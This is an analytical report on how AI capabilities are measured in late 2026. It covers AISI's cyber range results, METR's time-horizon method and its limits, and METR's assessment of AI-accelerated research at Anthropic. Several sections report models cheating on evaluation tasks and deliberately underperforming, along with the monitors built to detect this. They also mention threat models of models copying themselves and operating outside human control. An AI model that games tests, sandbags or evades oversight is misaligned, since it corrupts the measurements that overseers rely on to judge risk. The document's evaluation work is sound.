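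On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two models had completed its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is at least about 78% at the 95% confidence level. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

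AISI's test may already have been too easy for the best models when it was ready. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* says that AISI built its harder networks after the April test of Mythos Preview. Five months of work from April would have ended around September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AISI published its result three months after that release, so it confirmed OpenAI's warning about this model rather than giving an earlier one.

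A more realistic test can also be worse at showing gradual progress. The jump from complete failure to complete success gives less information than the step counts on The Last Ones. Without a planned route, there is no fixed list of steps to count, so it is harder to tell how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, and no human or AI team responded to the attack. A setup error also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once inside a company's network than of whether it could get in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test the two situations separately.

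AISI believes the models can probably do more than they showed, and that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide might improve the results. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But he also said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a good security team.

The NCSC nevertheless used the result to press organisations to treat cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date, fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and take offline any old systems they cannot protect. Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of the advice was new.

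How long organisations have to prepare depends partly on when such models become available without safeguards. AISI thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, may have comparable abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. That would leave between one and 13 months from the announcement. The shorter end deserves attention because AISI raised its forecasts throughout 2026 and progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

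### The cost of harder cyber tests

Zero Energy costs much less to run than it did to build. Experts took five months to design, build and secure the network, while 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price.

Tests that use real software have a different problem, because a model may have learned about any published vulnerability during training. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to EquiStamp, an outside evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and they would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

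At those prices, a set of 20 vulnerabilities, the size of OpenAI's internal test, would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the work of building the test. The test might also not stay useful for long. If the evaluators told the software makers about the flaws, the makers would fix and probably publish them, and later models could learn the answers. Keeping the flaws secret to preserve the test would leave everyone who used the software exposed.

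OpenAI avoided this expense by using vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. This works until a newer model has trained on data from those months, and then evaluators need a new set. They also have to wait for enough serious flaws to become public. AISI avoided buying undisclosed vulnerabilities by building a whole network, but five months of expert work did not produce a test that the best models would fail.

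One frontier AI company suggested to Canal that a cheaper solution would be to let its model look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet. Evaluators would then give the model internet access before they knew how well it could hack.

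## METR's time horizon

AISI's cyber estimates follow a method that METR introduced in March 2025 for software and AI research tasks. METR's version has become the best-known measure of AI progress. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, investors and AI researchers study its chart closely, and AI companies compete for the highest score. The results therefore reach people with the power to act on them, which is an unusual advantage for a warning. But by the spring of 2026 the best models could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, and METR could no longer measure the limits of their abilities.

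### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first needs to know how long tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), it assembled 170 tasks and had humans and AI agents attempt them. The tasks came from three sets, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as small tasks in operating computer software, harder software engineering problems, and machine learning research engineering. As in AISI's tests, a task's length is the time a person needs to finish it, regardless of how long the model takes.

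METR then runs each model about eight times on every task and records how often it succeeds. Models usually do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best match each model's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by e^*β*, whether from one hour to two or from eight to 16.

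A model with a four-hour horizon will therefore fail at some one-hour tasks and succeed at some eight-hour ones, so the horizon is not the longest task a model can complete. The measure also makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied the method to other benchmarks, excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a *β* below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by only 28%.

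### Why the success rate matters

On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long, a difference of about 3.4 doublings. The odds of success are four to one at the 80% horizon and even at the 50% horizon, so 3.4 × *β* must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. *β* is therefore about 0.4, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5.

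The average *β* in the original paper was roughly 0.6. With that slope and the same 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of about 58 minutes, more than twice its estimated 80% horizon.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, three months before Opus 4.5. On the same tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. Anyone who followed only the 80% figure would have seen almost no progress that autumn. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 at four hours, about nine times that of Opus 4.5, although METR had enlarged its set of tasks in between.

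The choice of success rate can also shift a warning by more than a year. If horizons double every four months and the slope stays at 0.4, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 14 months after the 50% horizon does.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and does not address reliability. This is a good objection when asking whether a company can give an engineer's job to a model. But a low bar may be right for misuse, because an attacker who can recognise a success can keep trying and discard the failures. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. A model trying to act without its operators noticing may get only one attempt, so a higher success rate is a better guide to that danger.

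### Values and doubling times

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, which it called Time Horizon 1.1. It recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models and left out the rest, mainly because they were no longer available, needed major changes to the testing software, or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR (2026) reported that the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. Some still changed a lot, such as GPT-5's, which rose from 137 minutes to 214. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and it acknowledged that changing them had slightly changed what it was estimating.

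In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme estimates. Fixing the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The first four figures in this table come from the January version.

| Model | Released or announced | 50% time horizon | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before |
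| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | After |

A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, so the correction makes little difference overall. The choice of starting date matters much more. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and METR's January 2026 data give three more estimates of the doubling time.

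| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2019 to January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |

Later estimates lie between the two fastest. In May 2026, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that horizons were doubling roughly every four months. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so the index's gain of 14 or 15 points a year also implies a doubling about every four months. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the measures share a bias towards programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose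 answers are harder to check.

The forecast depends on the starting date chosen for the trend. If the level of concern is a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, and the forecast starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the trend since 2024 reaches that level in January 2027, the trend since 2023 in June 2027, and the trend since 2019 in February 2028. A trend with a later starting date reflects a change of pace sooner, but it is based on fewer models, so a single unusual one can shift the result. All three forecasts assume that the pace will hold. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

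The starting point is uncertain too. The journalist Timothy B. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 3.7 doublings above the lower one, almost as many as it takes to get from 12 hours to 167. David Rein of METR told readers of the chart that when his team calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it".

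### The shortage of long tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that even the larger 1.1 set was nearly saturated by the end of February 2026. Only five of the 228 tasks in the 1.1 set take 16 hours or more.

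Five tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Suppose a model has an even chance of being able to do each one. There is a 19% chance that it can do at least four of them, and a 19% chance that it can do at most one. Running the model repeatedly on the same tasks doesn't solve this, because the repeats show how consistently it does those five tasks, not how well it would do on others of the same length.

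The lengths of the longest tasks are also less certain, because METR has timed people on few of them. If a task estimated at 20 hours takes people only ten, a model that completes it gets credit for an extra doubling.

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and in May put its time horizon at "at least 16 hours", adding that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The result did not appear on METR's chart until a month after Anthropic announced the model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart, explains that METR has limited capacity, so it may measure a model some time after its release or not at all.

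### How cheating changes the score

In June 2026, METR reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figure depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated, meaning it got a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

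There is no obviously correct way to count these attempts. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have done the work honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it may be unable to do. Leaving the attempts out would also distort the result if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, because METR would lose evidence on the tasks where it already has the least. Evaluators can try to judge whether the model would have succeeded without a shortcut, as Google did for two of Gemini 3 Pro's cyber challenges, but this is much harder for a task that takes a person two days.

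METR also uses automated monitors, which it says it has improved, to look for cheating and deliberate underperformance. Cheating the monitors miss still counts as success and makes the horizon too long, while underperformance makes it too short.

### Whether a lower bound is still a useful warning

A result of "at least 16 hours" is precise enough if the threshold for action is below 16 hours. A developer with an alert threshold of eight hours would know that Mythos Preview had crossed it, and a more exact figure would not change what the developer should do.

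The bound is much less useful for estimating how much time is left. Suppose again that the dangerous level is 167 hours and that horizons double every four months. The dangerous level was then about 13 months away if Mythos Preview's true horizon was 16 hours, but only about five months away if it was 66 hours, the top of the interval for Opus 4.6. A government could replace some vulnerable systems in 13 months but perhaps not in five. The bound also can't show further progress, because a model twice as capable as Mythos Preview would get the same result.

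METR has used time horizons to judge near-term risks. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max considered whether models might soon be able to automate AI research or copy themselves and operate outside human control. METR extrapolated the trend in capabilities six months ahead, having previously found that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to reach those dangers without a dramatic break in the trend. Over six months, the time horizon would grow about 2.8 times if it doubled every four months, and about 4.1 times if it doubled every 89 days. This extrapolation is a strong argument when the best model is clearly far below the dangerous level, but a much weaker one when evaluators can establish only a minimum for that model's horizon.

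The 80% horizon partly avoids this problem. Marcus notes that models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks if evaluators require a success rate above 50%, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours is well within the range where METR has many tasks. But this measure has its own weaknesses. A few faulty short tasks that no model can pass would lower it, and in late 2025 it barely changed just before it rose sharply.

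### Measuring by cost

In July 2026, METR tried a metric based on money rather than time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the humans only below that budget.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, participants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, including failed ideas, and cost roughly $2,500. It gave each of six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

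This approach gives partial credit and sets no upper limit on task length, so evaluators can see a model improving well before it overtakes people. But it covers only one problem, and METR calls its estimate of the human effort involved very uncertain. METR based this estimate on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind past improvements.

### The November 2026 update

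METR published a broader set of results on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) test publicly available models on skills that could speed up AI research, and the full title adds that these skills "are getting harder to measure". METR included more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

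The longer tasks raise the ceiling that METR hit with Mythos Preview, but estimating their length introduces error, which matters more as models improve. If its estimates for all the long tasks were twice the true figures, METR would overstate the best models' horizons by about one doubling.

Judgement matters because developers train models heavily on problems that a computer can mark, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Choosing a promising research direction is harder to train this way, because it may take months to find out whether the direction was a good one. A model might therefore get very good at METR's original tasks without becoming equally good at research.

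In one of the new tests, METR's researchers scored AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 still reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being something METR would want to use. Either way, AI could not yet do much to help replace saturated tests faster. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

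These judgements give a coarser warning than a time horizon does. Grades such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" have no doubling time, and nobody knows whether the next grade is three months or three years away. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. But the judgements do show progress on work that METR's original tasks left out, and moving up one grade in a year is fast enough to deserve attention.

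### How well the tasks represent real work

METR has been open about how its original tasks differ from ordinary work, and Nathan Witkin goes through several of these differences in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize a mistake. Lee adds that in real workplaces it is often unclear what needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

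Witkin also objects that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace many workers or pose severe risks. This goes too far as an argument against the trend. According to Naam, METR knew that specialists could be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers it timed. If specialists were ten times as fast at every task, all the horizons would be ten times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be misleading only if the error changed with task length, which is possible because specialists have more chances to save time through experience on long projects.

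Records of actual work are a better check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks by themselves. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. An average time horizon can therefore be far from the horizon for the particular skill an evaluator is worried about.

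Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and this kind of work is enormous. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's chart gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also argues that the real horizon at OpenAI is growing much more slowly than the chart predicts.

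That depends on the success rate, as it did with GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four percentages, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It doubles roughly every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These 80% figures are uncertain because they lie far outside the range of the data, but they are close to Naam's. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much more likely to finish long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

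A benchmark that overstates real capability can still be useful for early warning. A constant 33-fold gap would equal about five doublings. If each doubling takes four months, METR's chart would reach a dangerous level about 20 months before real capability did, giving developers time to prepare. But they would need to know the size of the gap, and it seems to be widening when measured at an 80% success rate.

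METR has also tried to measure real work directly, with randomised trials that compare how fast software developers work with and without AI. Models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, and newer ones appear to speed them up. But by February 2026, METR considered the method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. The results therefore probably understated the speedup. Many others were running several agents on different tasks at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task took.

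## AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic

Some of the programmers who use AI are building the next AI model. If AI speeds up their work, stronger models arrive sooner and may speed it up further. This shortens the time between an alert and the danger, whatever the danger is.

An alert set at a quarter of a dangerous level gives eight months' notice if capability doubles every four months. If AI research starts to go twice as fast, capability doubles every two months and the notice falls to four months. A developer that tests every three months could detect the alert level up to three months late. If it then needs four months to build safeguards, in the worst case it would finish one month early at the original pace but three months late at the faster pace. AI might help the developer build the safeguards faster, but it would be less help to a hospital replacing old equipment.

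A feedback loop also makes forecasts predict dangers too late. Suppose a danger arises 45 points above today's best models on Epoch's index. At a steady 15 points a year, models would reach it in three years. If the pace instead rises by half with every 15 points gained, the three 15-point gains take 12, eight and a little over five months, or about 25 months in total. A forecast based on the first year's pace would be almost 11 months too late.

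Anthropic has a capability threshold for automated R&D (research and development). According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, the threshold covers systems that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. These fields include weapons development and AI. Anthropic uses AI research as an early proxy for the others because it is the field the company understands best.

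### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, models had already saturated most of its automated tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. In its February risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met that threshold. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low.

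METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised this reasoning in May. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as 16 who put it at zero. A 40% chance that a model could soon do a researcher's job would be alarming, so the survey could not support a conclusion of very low risk.

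Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who had misread the question in the other direction had no chance to correct their answer. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, which didn't suggest that Anthropic had pressed people hard.

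One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, though it told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review. A correct summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report, and removed the objection when it updated the review.

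The survey's wording may also have led people to give lower answers. Staff were told in the opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the next safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and offering answers such as "below 1%". It also suggested tracking measures that might change earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency (how much computation a developer needs to reach a given result).

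METR's most important objection was that a survey about replacing researchers could miss an enormous speedup in research. If AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research, progress might speed up that much even though no model could replace a researcher entirely.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on the lack of credible reports that anyone had used the model to automate a dangerous field of research in the months since its release. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but the second part depends on months of public use, so Anthropic could not have had it in February, and no developer can use such evidence to decide whether to release a model.

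### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic used a more specific definition in its Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". A model that could fully automate AI research would also cross the threshold, but that is a much higher bar.

A doubling deals with METR's main objection, since AI can double the pace of research without replacing anyone. A doubling is hard to measure, though, because Anthropic can observe how fast its models improve but can only estimate how fast they would have improved without AI.

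In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The company still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

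*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR later read, was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

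Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was not false. But a reader would naturally think Anthropic had ruled out a doubling, and it had not. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Before then, outsiders had little evidence. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the speed-up from a single published figure: Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if he was right, the pace of model improvement may have risen less than researchers' output, since experiments may still have to wait for computing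 power.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try out the unreleased models for this work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

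In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are ones that a computer program or a language model can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or three times as fast.

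The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

These two judgements are compatible, because a warning threshold should come well before the danger. The delay of almost four months, from July 15 to November 5, is more worrying. The public had meanwhile read that the speed-up was below a factor of two. If capability doubles every four months, it nearly doubled before anyone outside Anthropic could respond to the warning.

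### How METR calculated the 1.9

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's original index places models and tests on one scale. In simplified form, a model of capability *C* should score

1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

on a test of difficulty *D*, where *α* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Fitting this equation to many models' results on many tests gives each model a single number, even if no two models took exactly the same tests.

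METR then found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two.

Unreleased models made a large difference to this result, because a lasting acceleration fits better when they are included. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Anthropic had finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An outside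 analyst with only public data would have had to wait for the releases to see the acceleration.

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. The scale is also partly a choice. If the hardest tests are further apart in difficulty than the analysis assumes, the newest models have gained more than their scores suggest, and if they are closer together, less. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

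METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated how fast the company was progressing, which would make the later acceleration look too large, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

The estimated speed-up could also be too high if Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025. If its normal pace was a quarter faster than the measured one, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR warned that models were increasingly saturating Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes the newest scores less reliable.

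| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

None of these figures is below one, so the evidence that Anthropic has sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular amount. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An unexpected result is somewhat more convincing because the researchers are less likely to have found it by looking for it.

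All the measurements concern well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledged that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade, may not have accelerated. Choosing which experiment to run next is a messy task and a large part of research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The threshold depends on AI's contribution, not on the total speed-up. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as another explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. Other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

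In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

A twelvefold gain for individuals can mean a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose AI makes half the work of improving a model 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 54% of the original time, which makes it only 1.8 times as fast. People may also spend the time they save on less valuable work. One researcher said staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. Presumably some of those experiments aren't worth running.

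Self-reports have other problems. In a survey of AI users published in May (METR, 2026), respondents reported a median speedup of three times, but said AI increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to two times. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even these figures.

METR's central estimates can be combined to check which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the old one. AI would then have multiplied that pace by about 1.6, well short of a doubling. But the threshold compares the present pace with the pace before AI assistance, and AI was already helping researchers between March 2024 and October 2025. If it had made them 25% faster by then, its total effect would be almost exactly a doubling.

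The estimates are therefore not enough to establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but they make it hard to say with confidence that it hadn't. METR reached a similar conclusion about the July models.

METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. METR also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. METR was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

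### The redactions

METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" because of Anthropic's redactions. METR had given Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the subjects it could not discuss, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks.

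Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying its safety framework, explained the company's reasons for the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

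This is a reasonable defence of keeping methods secret. If Anthropic had found a training technique that doubled its pace, publishing it could double its competitors' pace too. It is a weaker defence of the August report's wording, because Anthropic could have told the public what it wrote privately, that the speed-up was plausibly more than twofold, without revealing the cause.

The argument also doesn't apply in the same way to a government that could keep the details confidential. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. But seeing the evidence might not end the disagreement. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together.

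### The decision on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic had to apply the threshold again within days, for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi. Anthropic now estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Its published estimates had risen quickly, from at least 1.5 in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5. The company acknowledged that a change in the slope of its index explained the data better than the one-time jump it had reported before.

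Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it believed internal use of the model did not double the overall speed of its AI research, so it did not declare the threshold crossed.

Mowshowitz objected that the company's own numbers could not support this. Anthropic had refitted the trend 100 times to see how much the estimate varied, and 32 of the refits gave a speed-up of twofold or more. If that share is a fair guide to the probability that the threshold has been crossed, it is worth treating it as crossed as long as a miss would be more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic requires less evidence than this to treat a model as having reached CB-1, its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

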